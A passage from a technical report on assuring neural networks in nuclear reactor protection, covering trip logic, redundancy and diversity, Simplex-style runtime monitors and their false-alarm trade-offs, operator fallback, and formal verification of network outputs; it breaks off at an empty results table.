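In a de-energise-to-trip system, this OR logic takes very little hardware. The network's comparator drives a relay contact in series with the contacts of the conventional trip, so opening any one contact cuts the current to the breakers. If the network's contact is wired in parallel with the conventional ones instead, current flows until both paths are open, and the logic becomes AND.

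| Conventional trip | Network | OR logic | AND logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Trip | Trips | Trips |
| Trip | No trip | Trips | Keeps running |
| No trip | Trip | Trips | Keeps running |
| No trip | No trip | Keeps running | Keeps running |

The second row matters most. A network that wrongly returns 1.6 during an accident blocks the conventional trip under AND logic but has no effect on it under OR logic. AND logic suppresses false alarms but makes missed trips more likely. If the conventional trip misses 1 demand in 1,000 and the network misses 1 in 100, and they fail on different demands, the AND arrangement misses about 1 in 90, eleven times as many as with no network. The OR arrangement misses at most 1 in 1,000, even if the network never trips.

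This supports a strong claim that the design tolerates missed trips by the network. The claim needs no evidence about the network's accuracy, but it does need evidence that the network cannot interfere with other equipment. If the network and the conventional trip share a flow transmitter, an electrical fault in the network's computer might distort the signal to the conventional trip, so the designers must isolate the two electrically or give the network its own transmitter.

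Spurious trips are the main weakness. A network that produces a ratio every second produces about 31 million a year. If one in ten million is falsely low, the network will trip a healthy reactor about three times a year. Voting among copies of the network does little to prevent this, because the copies tend to make errors at the same time. Adelard considers earlier fault detection a real benefit of adding AI to existing protection, but warns that more spurious trips may cancel that benefit.

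*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports a small version of this problem in a self-driving golf cart. The cart's vision system sometimes judged an obstacle at a fixed, safe distance to be too close, and one such reading stopped the cart completely. The team proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive signals. The same remedy would suit a trip-only network, and the delay would not weaken the safety case because the conventional trips are not subject to it. The remedy filters out momentary noise, but a network that is wrong for a given plant condition will stay wrong as long as the condition lasts.

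A stricter filter would require the conventional channel to confirm each network trip. The logic then becomes conventional trip OR (network trip AND conventional trip). This is equivalent to the conventional trip alone, so the network no longer affects whether the reactor trips.

The protection that trip-only authority provides can also weaken over time. After some years without incident, engineers might relax a conventional set point, reasoning that the network would trip the reactor first. The plant would then depend on the network, even though the logic diagram had not changed. Trip-only authority is also unsuitable for functions that have no safe direction. A network with equivalent authority over the AP1000's depressurisation valves could cause a leak by opening them unnecessarily.

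### A network that adjusts the set point

In another arrangement, the network only proposes the trip set point, and a conventional limiter keeps the proposal within a fixed range. A conventional calculation estimates the margin, and a conventional comparator decides whether to trip. Plants already use set points that move with conditions, as in the Combustion Engineering trip on low coolant pressure, but those set points come from a formula that engineers can inspect.

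The safety claim is that every set point in the range protects the plant. Suppose the range is 1.30 to 1.40, the ratio must never fall below 1.15, and the rods take effect two seconds after the trip signal. In an accident that reduces the ratio by 0.05 per second, a set point of 1.30 is sufficient, because the ratio falls only to 1.20 before the rods act. In a faster accident that reduces it by 0.10 per second, the same set point lets it fall to 1.10. Protecting against both accidents requires a set point of at least 1.35, so the claim is false for this range, even though every value in it is adequate for the slower accident.

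If the designers raise the bottom of the range to 1.35, the tolerance claim holds against the network's errors. A wrong set point may still trip the plant needlessly. If the network suddenly moves the set point from 1.35 to 1.40 while the reactor is running at 1.38, the plant will trip before the operators can reduce power. As with output limits, false measurements would make the conventional calculation wrong whatever the set point.

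But the operators may now wonder why they need the network. Analysts have shown that a set point of 1.35 is safe in all conditions, so the plant could keep it there and have the most operating freedom the range allows. The network can only make the trip more cautious. To give the operators more room, it would have to lower the set point to 1.30 whenever the faster accident is impossible, and the plant would then rely on the network to identify those conditions correctly.

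The same reasoning applies to the clipped correction, where the plant could run a conventional trip at 1.25. It applies less to quantities whose best value lies between the limits. Adelard regards optimisation tasks, such as reducing temperature variation during transients, as particularly well suited to bounded outputs. A network can be useful every day in such tasks and still do no harm when it is wrong.

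### A conventional system that can protect the plant alone

If the designers want the network's trip to act before the others, perhaps because it follows the margin more closely than any single measurement does, they can back it up with a diverse conventional system. The network's channels trip at an estimated ratio of 1.30. The conventional system has its own transmitters, logic and power supplies, and trips on low flow, low pressure or high power at settings somewhat further from normal operation. Calvert Cliffs staggers its two conventional trips in the same way.

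The logic is again OR, but the proof is harder than for trip-only authority. With trip-only authority, the conventional trips keep the settings that earlier accident analyses have already justified. In this design the backup acts later, when the accident has gone further, so analysts must repeat every accident calculation assuming the network never trips. If the fuel survives in all of them, analysts can claim in the safety case that another component prevents the hazard. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend a similar approach, deploying the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to keep unknown failures from causing harm.

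Shared causes, such as the same calibration error in both sets of flow transmitters, can defeat the backup. If developers trained the network on results from the same subchannel code that analysts used to choose the backup's settings, one error in the code can make both trips late. Besides missing a trip, a network that also controls the power or pressure might drive the plant into a condition that the backup's designers never considered.

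Adelard doubts that AI will usually have a conventional system as a backup, but plants already protect the boiling margin conventionally. This protection helps the safety argument but weakens the case for using the network. Adelard says that if a conventional system does the job adequately and reliably, it may be hard to show that adding AI reduces the risk further.

### The trade-off between trust and safety credit

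Safety credit is the reliance that a safety case places on a component to keep the plant within its limits, and none of the four arrangements gives the network any. In each, analysts show that the plant is safe whatever the network does, so the analysis would still hold if the network were disconnected. The network therefore cannot justify operating the plant any differently. It may still make the plant safer, for instance by tripping the reactor a little earlier in some accidents, but analysts cannot count that improvement in the safety case.

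Operators may want more than that. Furlong and colleagues note that critical heat flux ultimately limits many operating reactors and affects their operational flexibility and how well they use their fuel. Suppose the set point of 1.30 includes an allowance for errors in predicting critical heat flux. If operators could rely on a network with smaller errors, they might reduce the set point to 1.20. Because the actual heat flow is the denominator of the ratio, the reactor could then produce about 8 per cent more power before tripping, with all other conditions unchanged.

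That extra power depends on the network being right. If the network overestimates the critical heat flux by 15 per cent, the true ratio at the new set point is 1.04, barely above the value at which the steam film forms. At the old set point, the same error would have left a ratio of 1.13. Larger errors occurred in the tests by Furlong and colleagues, where the best hybrid was wrong by more than 25 per cent in about 6 per cent of cases. The lookup table was wrong by that much in 22 per cent of cases, but engineers have long experience of where conventional methods go wrong and set their allowances accordingly.

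A conventional backup does not solve this problem. If it keeps its old settings, it trips the plant before the operators can use the additional power. If engineers loosen the settings, they can no longer use conventional analysis to show that the backup alone protects the fuel. The safety argument must then rely on the network's better predictions, so it must take credit for the network.

There are two partial solutions. The first is to use the network in advance and check its answers before the plant depends on them. Adelard describes this for design work, in which AI searches a very large number of options and conventional methods verify the one it finds. A network could propose settings for the next fuel cycle, and engineers could spend weeks testing them with a subchannel code. The safety case would then rely on the code's results, not the network's. A trip has to act within seconds,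 which leaves no time for such checks.

The other way is to claim only a little reliability for the network. If a function must have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 and the conventional backup achieves 1 in 1,000, the network only has to catch nine in ten of the demands that the backup misses. Those demands are probably the difficult ones, so a good record on ordinary demands is weak evidence that the network will handle them.

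### Four copies of one network

A designer who needs credit for the network might try to make it more dependable, and redundancy is the usual method. Redundancy works well for transmitters, but with identical networks it works only against some faults. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), which reports experiments with pairs of image-recognition networks, explains that two identical networks should give the same output for every input, so comparing them should reveal only random hardware errors, such as radiation flipping a bit in memory. Four copies of the boiling-margin network would likewise outvote a damaged processor or a single broken transmitter, but not an error in the weights, because every copy has it.

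Measurement noise makes the four channels read slightly different values, which can protect the vote from a network error only if the error covers a very small range of conditions. Suppose the network returns a false margin of 1.6 whenever the flow reads between 91.9 and 92.2 per cent, and the four channels read 91.7, 92.0, 92.1 and 92.3. Two copies are wrong, but the other two correctly calculate a low margin, and two votes are enough to trip. If the false region extends from 91 to 93 per cent, all four copies return the false margin and none votes to trip.

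### Separately trained networks

Developers can train four different networks instead. They can start each from different random weights, show it the examples in a different order, give it a different part of the data or choose a different internal structure. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the full benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misinterpret things in the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from two large studies of conventional programs that a diverse pair fails on average ten to a hundred times less often than one program, though this gain is usually well below what independence would predict. One explanation is that some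 inputs are difficult for every team.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how often different neural networks fail together. They ran five detectors with different architectures on images from a driving simulator. Averaged over the images, a single detector was correct for 80.6 per cent of the objects, and at least one of the five was correct for 95.6 per cent. All five were wrong in the remaining 4.4 per cent of cases, where no voting scheme could have recovered the correct answer. If each detector had been wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the others, all five would have failed together in about 0.03 per cent of cases, less than a hundredth of the observed rate. Combining similar designs helped less, as two detectors from the same family covered 84.5 per cent of the objects between them, while an unrelated pair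 covered 92.9 per cent. These percentages do not carry over to a reactor, because detecting objects in street scenes is a very different task from estimating a ratio.

An international benchmark on critical heat flux shows how much separate developers may have in common. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 models, most of them neural networks, from 31 institutions. All the teams had the same public database of 24,579 measurements, all from uniformly heated tubes. The organisers tested the models on 560 measurements that the teams had not seen. The models generally did well within the range of the database, but their errors grew considerably for wider tubes or higher flows. Some models still gave reasonable predictions there. The models disagreed widely where the database had gaps, even inside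 its overall range.

For a trip, networks that disagree are better than networks that agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the true ratio is 1.2 at a condition missing from the data, and each network is equally likely to land above or below the set point of 1.3. Copies of one network then miss the trip half the time. Four networks with independent errors miss it only when at least three land above the set point, which happens about 31 per cent of the time (5 in 16). So diversity helps somewhat even here, but it also causes more spurious trips when the reactor is healthy.

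The gain shrinks if the data make all the networks err in the same direction. In a rod bundle, unlike in a tube, water crosses between channels and spacer grids stir the flow. Furlong and colleagues nevertheless found that networks trained only on tubes transferred well to most bundles. They also trained each of their models twenty times, and the mean error hardly varied. This shows that the method is stable, but the value of a vote depends on whether the twenty versions go wrong at the same points, which the mean error does not show.

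Close agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that separately trained networks may converge on nearly the same solution and agree closely even when it is inaccurate. Adelard accepts that changing the order or selection of the training data may provide some diversity, but says that the effect is unpredictable and that developers would have to repeat the testing for each version. It considers incorrect data and incomplete requirements much more significant common causes of failure, and small variations in training do not remove them. Gaps in the specification were an important source of shared faults in N-version programming, and gaps in shared training data can have the same effect on networks.

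Retraining can undo the diversity developers have achieved. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts computer traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had got right before. If another channel tends to fail on those same sessions, the retrained network no longer makes up for its errors. The team did not test whether this happens in practice, but found nothing to rule it out. Developers who improve one of four networks would therefore have to measure again how often all four fail together, because that rate can rise even if every network's average accuracy improves.

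## Design analysis: detecting a doubtful output and switching to a fallback

A lost signal trips the channel even if no one knows the cause, but voting cannot reveal a false margin that every network returns. Designers can try to handle false margins the same way as lost signals by adding a runtime monitor that looks for signs of a doubtful output. When the monitor finds one, the plant stops using the network and switches to a fallback channel, which uses a simpler function with conventional assurance, such as a trip on low flow. In the simplest version, the monitor only cuts the current to the channel's relays.

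The network could receive some safety credit in such a design, because the plant relies on its output as long as the monitor detects no problem. But the safety case then depends on the monitor, which must detect dangerous errors in time without repeatedly tripping a reactor that is operating normally.

### The Simplex architecture

Most work on these designs starts from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its three parts: a complex controller that runs the plant well but that engineers may not be able to verify fully, a safety controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses which of the two commands the plant. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the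 aircraft and pulls it up.

The decision module has to switch while the safety controller can still keep the plant safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and as recoverable if the safety controller can keep the plant in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

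The network in the earlier example regulates coolant pressure with a spray valve, and the pressure must stay above, say, 130 bar. The fallback controller closes the valve and turns on heaters, but the pressure can fall another 5 bar before these actions take effect. The recoverable region therefore starts at 135 bar, and the decision logic must switch to the fallback somewhat above that.

*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, gives an exact rule for how far above. The decision logic runs once every period Δ and works out every state that the plant could reach within 2Δ under any possible command:

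switch if any state reachable within 2Δ lies outside the recoverable region

The first period covers the wait until the next check, and the second gives the fallback controller time to run before the plant leaves the region. If Δ is 2 seconds and a fully open valve lowers the pressure by at most 0.5 bar per second, the pressure can fall 2 bar in two periods, so the logic switches to the fallback at 137 bar. The proof depends only on the range of the network's commands, so it would also hold for a controller that chose commands at random within that range.

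The design also needs a rule for returning control to the network. *SOTER* allows this only when the plant is in a smaller region where no command could endanger it for the next two periods. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds a minimum time under the fallback controller so that the plant settles first. A reactor trip needs no such rule because the reactor stays shut down until the operators restart it.

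Designers can calculate the switching boundary in advance, or the decision logic can calculate it during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the first option takes very little computing time but can be overcautious, while the second lets the plant use the complex controller more but risks missing a deadline. A protection engineer would probably choose the first, because 137 bar is then another set point for a comparator.

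The guarantee covers only faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if a fault in the operating system crashes the decision module or the safety controller, the plant loses its protection. In a reactor, the fallback and the decision logic would therefore need hardware separate from the neural network's computer.

A more serious obstacle to using Simplex for the boiling margin is that no instrument measures the boiling ratio. In the spray example, the decision logic needs only the pressure, which a transmitter measures, so it does not depend on the network being right. For the boiling margin, the network's output is the plant's estimate of how close it is to danger. The logic therefore cannot compare the true ratio with a boundary and has to check the estimate by other signs.

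### Time to act

However the monitor works, it must work quickly. Suppose that early in an accident, with the true ratio at 1.45, the network starts to return false values. The ratio is falling steadily and must not go below 1.15. Everything that happens before the rods take effect uses up some of that room, so the plant is safe only if

detection time + switching time + actuation time < (ratio when the error starts − lowest safe ratio) ÷ rate of fall

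If the ratio falls by 0.10 per second, the right-hand side is 0.30 ÷ 0.10, or 3.0 seconds. On the left-hand side, detection takes up to 0.3 seconds if the monitor checks the network ten times a second and requires three doubtful readings in a row. Switching takes 0.1 seconds and the rods need 2.0 seconds. The total is 2.4 seconds, by which time the ratio has fallen to 1.21. If the designers require ten doubtful readings in a row, perhaps because the monitor has been raising false alarms, detection takes up to 1.0 second. The total becomes 3.1 seconds and the ratio reaches 1.14, which is too low.

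The calculation also assumes that the network's output looks doubtful as soon as it is wrong. If a wrong output looks normal for the first second, that second counts as detection time.

### What a monitor can check

Adelard sorts monitors into environment monitors, which check the inputs and operating conditions, health monitors, which check the network's internal state, and behaviour monitors, which check its outputs. Its architecture also divides the possible conditions into regions. The system remains safe in the safe region, and its supplier's specifications and tests indicate that it works well in the effective region. The operational envelope, where the system normally runs, should lie inside both. The system may recover without help if a disturbance pushes it out of the envelope but not out of either region. The monitors should intervene once either safety or effectiveness is lost.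 But Adelard warns that isolated failures may remain inside the effective region, and a monitor that checks only the boundary will miss them.

The simplest environment monitor is a range check on each measurement. It catches a broken wire that makes the flow read zero, which a watchdog timer would not. Engineers can verify a range check like any other comparator. However, it accepts any set of values that are each within range. If the flow transmitters read 95 per cent when the real flow is 70 per cent, the reading still passes the check.

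An out-of-distribution detector compares the inputs with the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list sensor and software faults among the causes of unusual inputs, for example a module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. This kind of mix-up is easy to detect in a reactor, where coolant at 290 °C would appear as 554 if reported in Fahrenheit. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish conditions for which the training data are inadequate from conditions that the data cover but the network failed to learn. A detector that checks only the inputs is unlikely to catch the second kind, because those inputs resemble the training data.

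Unusual inputs are not always dangerous. Lin and Dutta (2025) therefore argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that detecting them is of limited use. For example, a reactor at very low power might be far outside the training data but also far from boiling, so tripping it would have no benefit.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used 2,212 synthetic images to test monitors for a neural network that locates the runway in landing images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range specified for a landing. Another compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images and rejected extreme values. A third compared values inside the network with those recorded during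 correct detections.

| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal values | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors caught largely different errors, since together they caught nearly as many as the sum of their separate counts. Even so, they missed more than half the errors and rejected over three correct outputs for every error they caught.

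The team then applied fifteen variations of blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. In five of them, the image-property monitor rejected every image, including those the network got right. With a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of the images, and the monitor missed most of these errors, catching them on only 6.0 per cent of all images. The monitor apparently responded to how much a corruption changed the four image properties it measured, which does not reliably indicate how much the corruption affected the network. These were deliberately simple monitors for a difficult visual task, and a network with four numerical inputs should be easier to monitor. But the same mismatch could arise if a small shift in flow made the boiling-margin network inaccurate.

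Health monitors are meant to detect errors more directly by measuring the network's own uncertainty. Developers may train the network to output a confidence value with its answer, or test whether the answer changes when the inputs change slightly. Adelard considers any such value an approximation at best, and says engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. A network can wrongly return 1.6 with high confidence because nothing in its training contradicted that value.

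Disagreement between separately trained networks is another sign of uncertainty. A monitor could raise the alarm when the highest and lowest of four estimates differ by more than 0.1. It would catch an error that only one network makes, but not one that they all share.

Physics offers the best check for a reactor. In steady operation, the heat that the coolant carries away must match the reactor's power:

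power = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If full flow warms the water by 30 °C at full power, 80 per cent flow warms it by 37.5 °C. A monitor that receives readings of full power, full flow and a 37.5 °C rise can therefore detect that at least one is false, even though each is plausible alone and all four flow transmitters agree. This check would expose a calibration error shared by all four transmitters, which comparing them with one another would miss. During a fast transient, the outlet temperature lags behind the power by some seconds, so the designers have to loosen the check when an accident is developing.

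A behaviour monitor can also compare the network's ratio with a conventional calculation. The calculation can be less accurate than the network because it only has to reveal large errors, but the monitor will not detect smaller ones. Suppose the true ratio is 1.20, the conventional calculation gives 1.25, and the monitor tolerates a difference of 0.28. The monitor rejects a network output of 1.60 but accepts 1.45, although both are well above the set point of 1.30 and either would prevent the trip.

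### When the monitor is trained as well

The physics check needs no training because engineers know the relation it enforces. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, explain that where no specification exists, a monitor has to learn from samples which inputs are safe. In their proposal, developers record values from inside the network for many past decisions, group similar ones and draw a box around each group. A new decision passes if it falls in a box of correct decisions and fails if it falls in a box of errors. The resulting guarantee would have the form

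P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

which means that one can be confident, to a degree of at least 1 − δ, that errors are no more frequent than ε. Bensalem and colleagues leave the final step of the derivation to future work.

A trained monitor has the same problem as the network it checks, because nobody can list the inputs that make it fail. An accident missing from the network's training data is probably missing from the monitor's too. Adelard notes that out-of-distribution methods all assume that training and operational data have the same distribution, and concludes that designers should not rely on these methods heavily at present.

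The monitored system can still be better than the network alone, since an error gets through only if the monitor misses it. If the network is wrong on 1 demand in 100 and the monitor misses a tenth of those errors, 1 demand in 1,000 goes wrong. But this miss rate has to be measured on the errors the network actually makes in accident conditions. A monitor that recognises 90 per cent of artificially corrupted inputs may recognise a far smaller share of those errors. In the runway experiment, the monitor that used internal values did worst under the strongest noise, when the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the images. It caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor is more sensitive to anything that disturbs the network, because it works on the network's own values.

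Another approach is to predict harm to the plant instead of errors in the network, since some errors are harmless. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, give the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance. Their monitor is a second network that forecasts a safety measure three seconds ahead, such as an aircraft's distance from the centre line while taxiing, and uses the pessimistic end of the forecast to decide whether to warn. One of its inputs is the recent true value of that measure, which for the aircraft comes from satellite positioning. Nothing supplies the true boiling ratio in the same way, so the method would suit the spray valve better than the margin estimator.

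### Letting the safety layer use a network's output

Simplex designs normally keep the network's outputs out of the safety layer (the decision logic and the fallback), because a network error could then defeat the safety layer too. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule for a self-driving car and proves when it is permissible to do so. The car's network detects obstacles, and a verified detector that uses laser range measurements brakes the car if the network misses one. On its own, this detector cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for harmless ones. *Synergistic Simplex* lets it use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

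The proof represents the software as a graph whose links can pass on faults. The safety layer may use only outputs that are independent of the function it guards, meaning that no path in the graph connects them in either direction. This rule excludes upstream outputs, from which the guarded function is computed, because one fault could then corrupt both the function and its guard. It also excludes downstream outputs, which would create a loop that the analysis does not cover. Under these conditions, a missed obstacle cannot cause a collision as long as the lane estimate is right, the sensors work, the obstacles are stationary and the car keeps within a verified speed.

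The simulations used ten runs for each design and scenario. With an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone hit it every time, while the older one-way design and the new one always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no collisions, but the older design completed the route in one of ten runs and the new one in seven. The architecture also has a link in the other direction, which lets the network replan around a hazard before the safety layer overrides it. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with this link.

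The price appears when the lane estimate and the obstacle detection are both wrong. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that an unguarded obstacle error does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. Then:

| Design | Chance of an accident when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| One-way Simplex | f₁ |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |
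| Network alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ |

Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because a car with a faulty lane estimate is in danger anyway, but this reasoning does not apply well to a reactor. Suppose a second network detects when a coolant pump has stopped, and the monitor on the boiling-margin network uses the second network's output to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. The plant does not need the pump network for anything else, so f₁ is zero. The one-way design then has no chance of an accident from this pair of errors. The synergistic design has a chance of f₂ × f₃, or 1 in 4 if each is one half, because relying on the pump network creates a new way to lose protection.

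Independence in the graph is also weak evidence that two outputs won't be wrong at the same time. In the car, both outputs come from one model with the same camera and laser inputs. In the reactor, a false flow reading could cause errors in the pump network and the margin network at once.

### The cost of false alarms

As Bensalem and colleagues point out, a monitor that rejects every input makes the network safe but useless. A practical monitor needs a threshold for rejection, and in a reactor that threshold has to make false alarms very rare. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes about 315 million checks a year. If one check in 100 million raises a false alarm, and each false alarm trips the reactor, the plant has about three spurious trips a year.

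We can illustrate the drawback of such tolerance with the monitor that compares the network's ratio with a conventional calculation and raises the alarm when the network's ratio is higher by more than a threshold. We assume the difference is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 in a healthy plant, and a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10 when the network makes a dangerous error.

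| Threshold | False alarms a year | Dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| 0.25 | about 90 | 16% |
| 0.28 | about 3 | 24% |
| 0.30 | about 1 every 3 years | 31% |

In this example, limiting false alarms to three a year means missing about a quarter of the dangerous errors. The numbers are invented, but every monitor with overlapping curves has this trade-off, and only a better signal can reduce both false alarms and missed errors. The table also treats each check as independent. Real noise often lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so false alarms would come in clusters. This would cause fewer separate trips than the table suggests, but it would also make requiring several alarms in a row less effective at preventing them.

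Engineers can measure the false alarm rate more easily than the rate of missed errors. A year of normal operation with the monitor connected to a recorder provides 315 million checks and a direct count of the false alarms. The missed errors occur in accidents, and the plant may never have one. There will be steady pressure to raise the threshold, because plant staff can see the trips that a low threshold causes but not the greater risk of missed errors that comes with a higher one.

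Measured false-alarm rates are far too high for a reactor trip. The combined runway monitors wrongly rejected 31.1 per cent of all images, about 30 million times the rate of one in 100 million, and Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability insufficient for safety-critical systems. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) also reports frequent fallback, in a trained electricity-grid controller that hands over to a conventional optimisation program when its uncertainty is high. At one setting the fallback took over in 75.8 per cent of the test episodes and removed 94.0 per cent of the excess cost of breaking the grid's operating limits in critical states. A looser setting lowered fallback use to 61.5 per cent and the cost reduction to 88.0 per cent. Frequent fallback is acceptable on a grid because the conventional program runs it well,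 whereas a tripped reactor produces no electricity.

False alarms would be less disruptive if the channel switched to a conventional trip at a ratio of 1.35 instead of tripping. If the plant is running at 1.50, the operators may notice only a warning light. But if they have used the network's accuracy to run the plant at 1.33, switching to the fallback trips the reactor. False alarms therefore become more disruptive as operators rely on the network to run the plant closer to the limit.

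### Human operators as the fallback

Where an AI function has no conventional backup, Adelard expects a person to take over when a monitor raises the alarm. An operator would not have enough time to do this for the boiling margin. Sharifi and colleagues use three seconds as the minimum time a driver needs to take control of a car at 30 miles an hour. In the accident worked out above, only three seconds were available in total, and the control rods needed two of them, leaving one for the operator. A control room operator would also have to find the right indication among many before acting.

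Slower functions give people time to intervene. Removing decay heat takes hours or days, so a network that recommends a change of valve position could wait for approval. Adelard considers human approval of key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, though possibly unsuitable where decisions must be rapid. But time alone is not enough, as the slow diagnosis of the isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi showed.

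Operators can correct an error only if they suspect one. Adelard notes that some errors, such as a wrong but highly plausible output, produce no symptom that a person could recognise. An operator who sees a margin of 1.6 on the display cannot tell from the number alone whether it is correct. Operators may also trust the network too much because it has been right for years, even though the plant or its sensors have since drifted away from the training data. Or they may assume that it handles difficult cases as well as it handles simple ones.

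False alarms give designers a reason to raise the threshold. If the monitor raises three false alarms a year and the network makes one dangerous error in 30 years, only about one alarm in 90 is real. Adelard warns that operators may come to ignore a system with many false positives, even when an alarm is real. The threshold therefore affects the human fallback as well as the automatic one. If it is low enough to catch most errors, operators may stop acting on the alarms.

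Adelard says operators must also be able to do the network's task without it, by hand or with conventional tools, but recognises that a plant owner may adopt AI partly to employ less skilled and less costly staff. Operators who take over from a network once in several years get almost no practice on the job, so the plant would have to provide regular simulator training with the network switched off.

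Operators are likely to have to take over when the plant is already behaving abnormally, because those conditions often also cause the monitor to flag the network's output as doubtful. Adelard says operators should be able to see the system's status and recent changes, and should have a way to return to a trusted state. Designers can ease the handover further by letting an automatic fallback act first. If the spray valve closes automatically at 137 bar and the fallback controller then holds the pressure, the operators have time to find out which reading or output was wrong before they decide whether to use the network again.

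## Proof and statistical testing: how much reliability can be shown

A monitor checks the network while the plant is running, but engineers can also assess a fixed network before installing it. They can try to prove that it never gives a dangerous output under stated conditions, or test it on so many simulated accidents that a high failure rate becomes implausible. A safety case that relies on the network would probably need both, because a proof does not give a probability of failure on demand (pfd) and testing does not cover inputs that fall between the tested ones.

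### What a proof establishes

Formal verification of a network means proving that every input in a stated region gives an acceptable output. The engineer writes one condition that defines the region and another that defines an unacceptable output. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) explains that a program called a verifier then checks whether any input in the region gives an unacceptable output. If the verifier finds such an input, the engineer has a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network behaves acceptably throughout the region. The verifier may also run out of time and return no answer.

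Suppose the subchannel code shows that the boiling ratio is below 1.28 whenever power is above 100 per cent and flow is below 80 per cent, at normal pressure and temperature. The engineer could then ask the verifier to prove this:

for every power from 100 to 110 per cent and every flow from 60 to 80 per cent, network ratio < 1.30

A successful proof would rule out a false 1.6 anywhere in that region. Adelard's objection that a network can fail between tested points would then not apply within the region, because the verifier does not work by testing points.

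### Bounding the output

No program can try infinitely many inputs, so a verifier calculates limits on the output instead. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a range of values through the network one step at a time. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Take a very small network whose inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1:

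y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2.

The true maximum is 1. If a is larger than b, the second unit outputs zero, and if b is larger, the first one does, so y is the distance between a and b. The limit of 2 is correct but loose, because interval bounds do not account for the fact that the two units cannot both reach 1 at once. An engineer could not use this method to prove that y ≤ 1.5, although the statement is true.

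Stronger verifiers keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Replacing both units with their lines gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the limit is exact. This method, called linear bound propagation, is not always exact, because each line lies up to 0.5 above the unit it replaces, and these gaps accumulate in a network with many layers. Verifiers also bound each unit from below with a line, and some adjust the slopes of these lines to get the tightest overall limit.

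If the limit is still too loose, the verifier divides the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. When a ≥ b, the second unit is zero and y = a − b, which is at most 1. The other case gives the same limit by symmetry. Dividing the input ranges also works here. If the verifier splits the ranges of a and b at 0.5, even plain interval bounds give a limit of 1 in each of the four resulting boxes.

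A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. Verifiers succeed on such networks only because a good bound can settle a huge number of combinations at once.

### How far verifiers reach

Research teams compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports results for very different kinds of networks. A case counts as settled if, within the time limit, the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. The table shows the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

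| Task | Inputs | Adjustable numbers in the network | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
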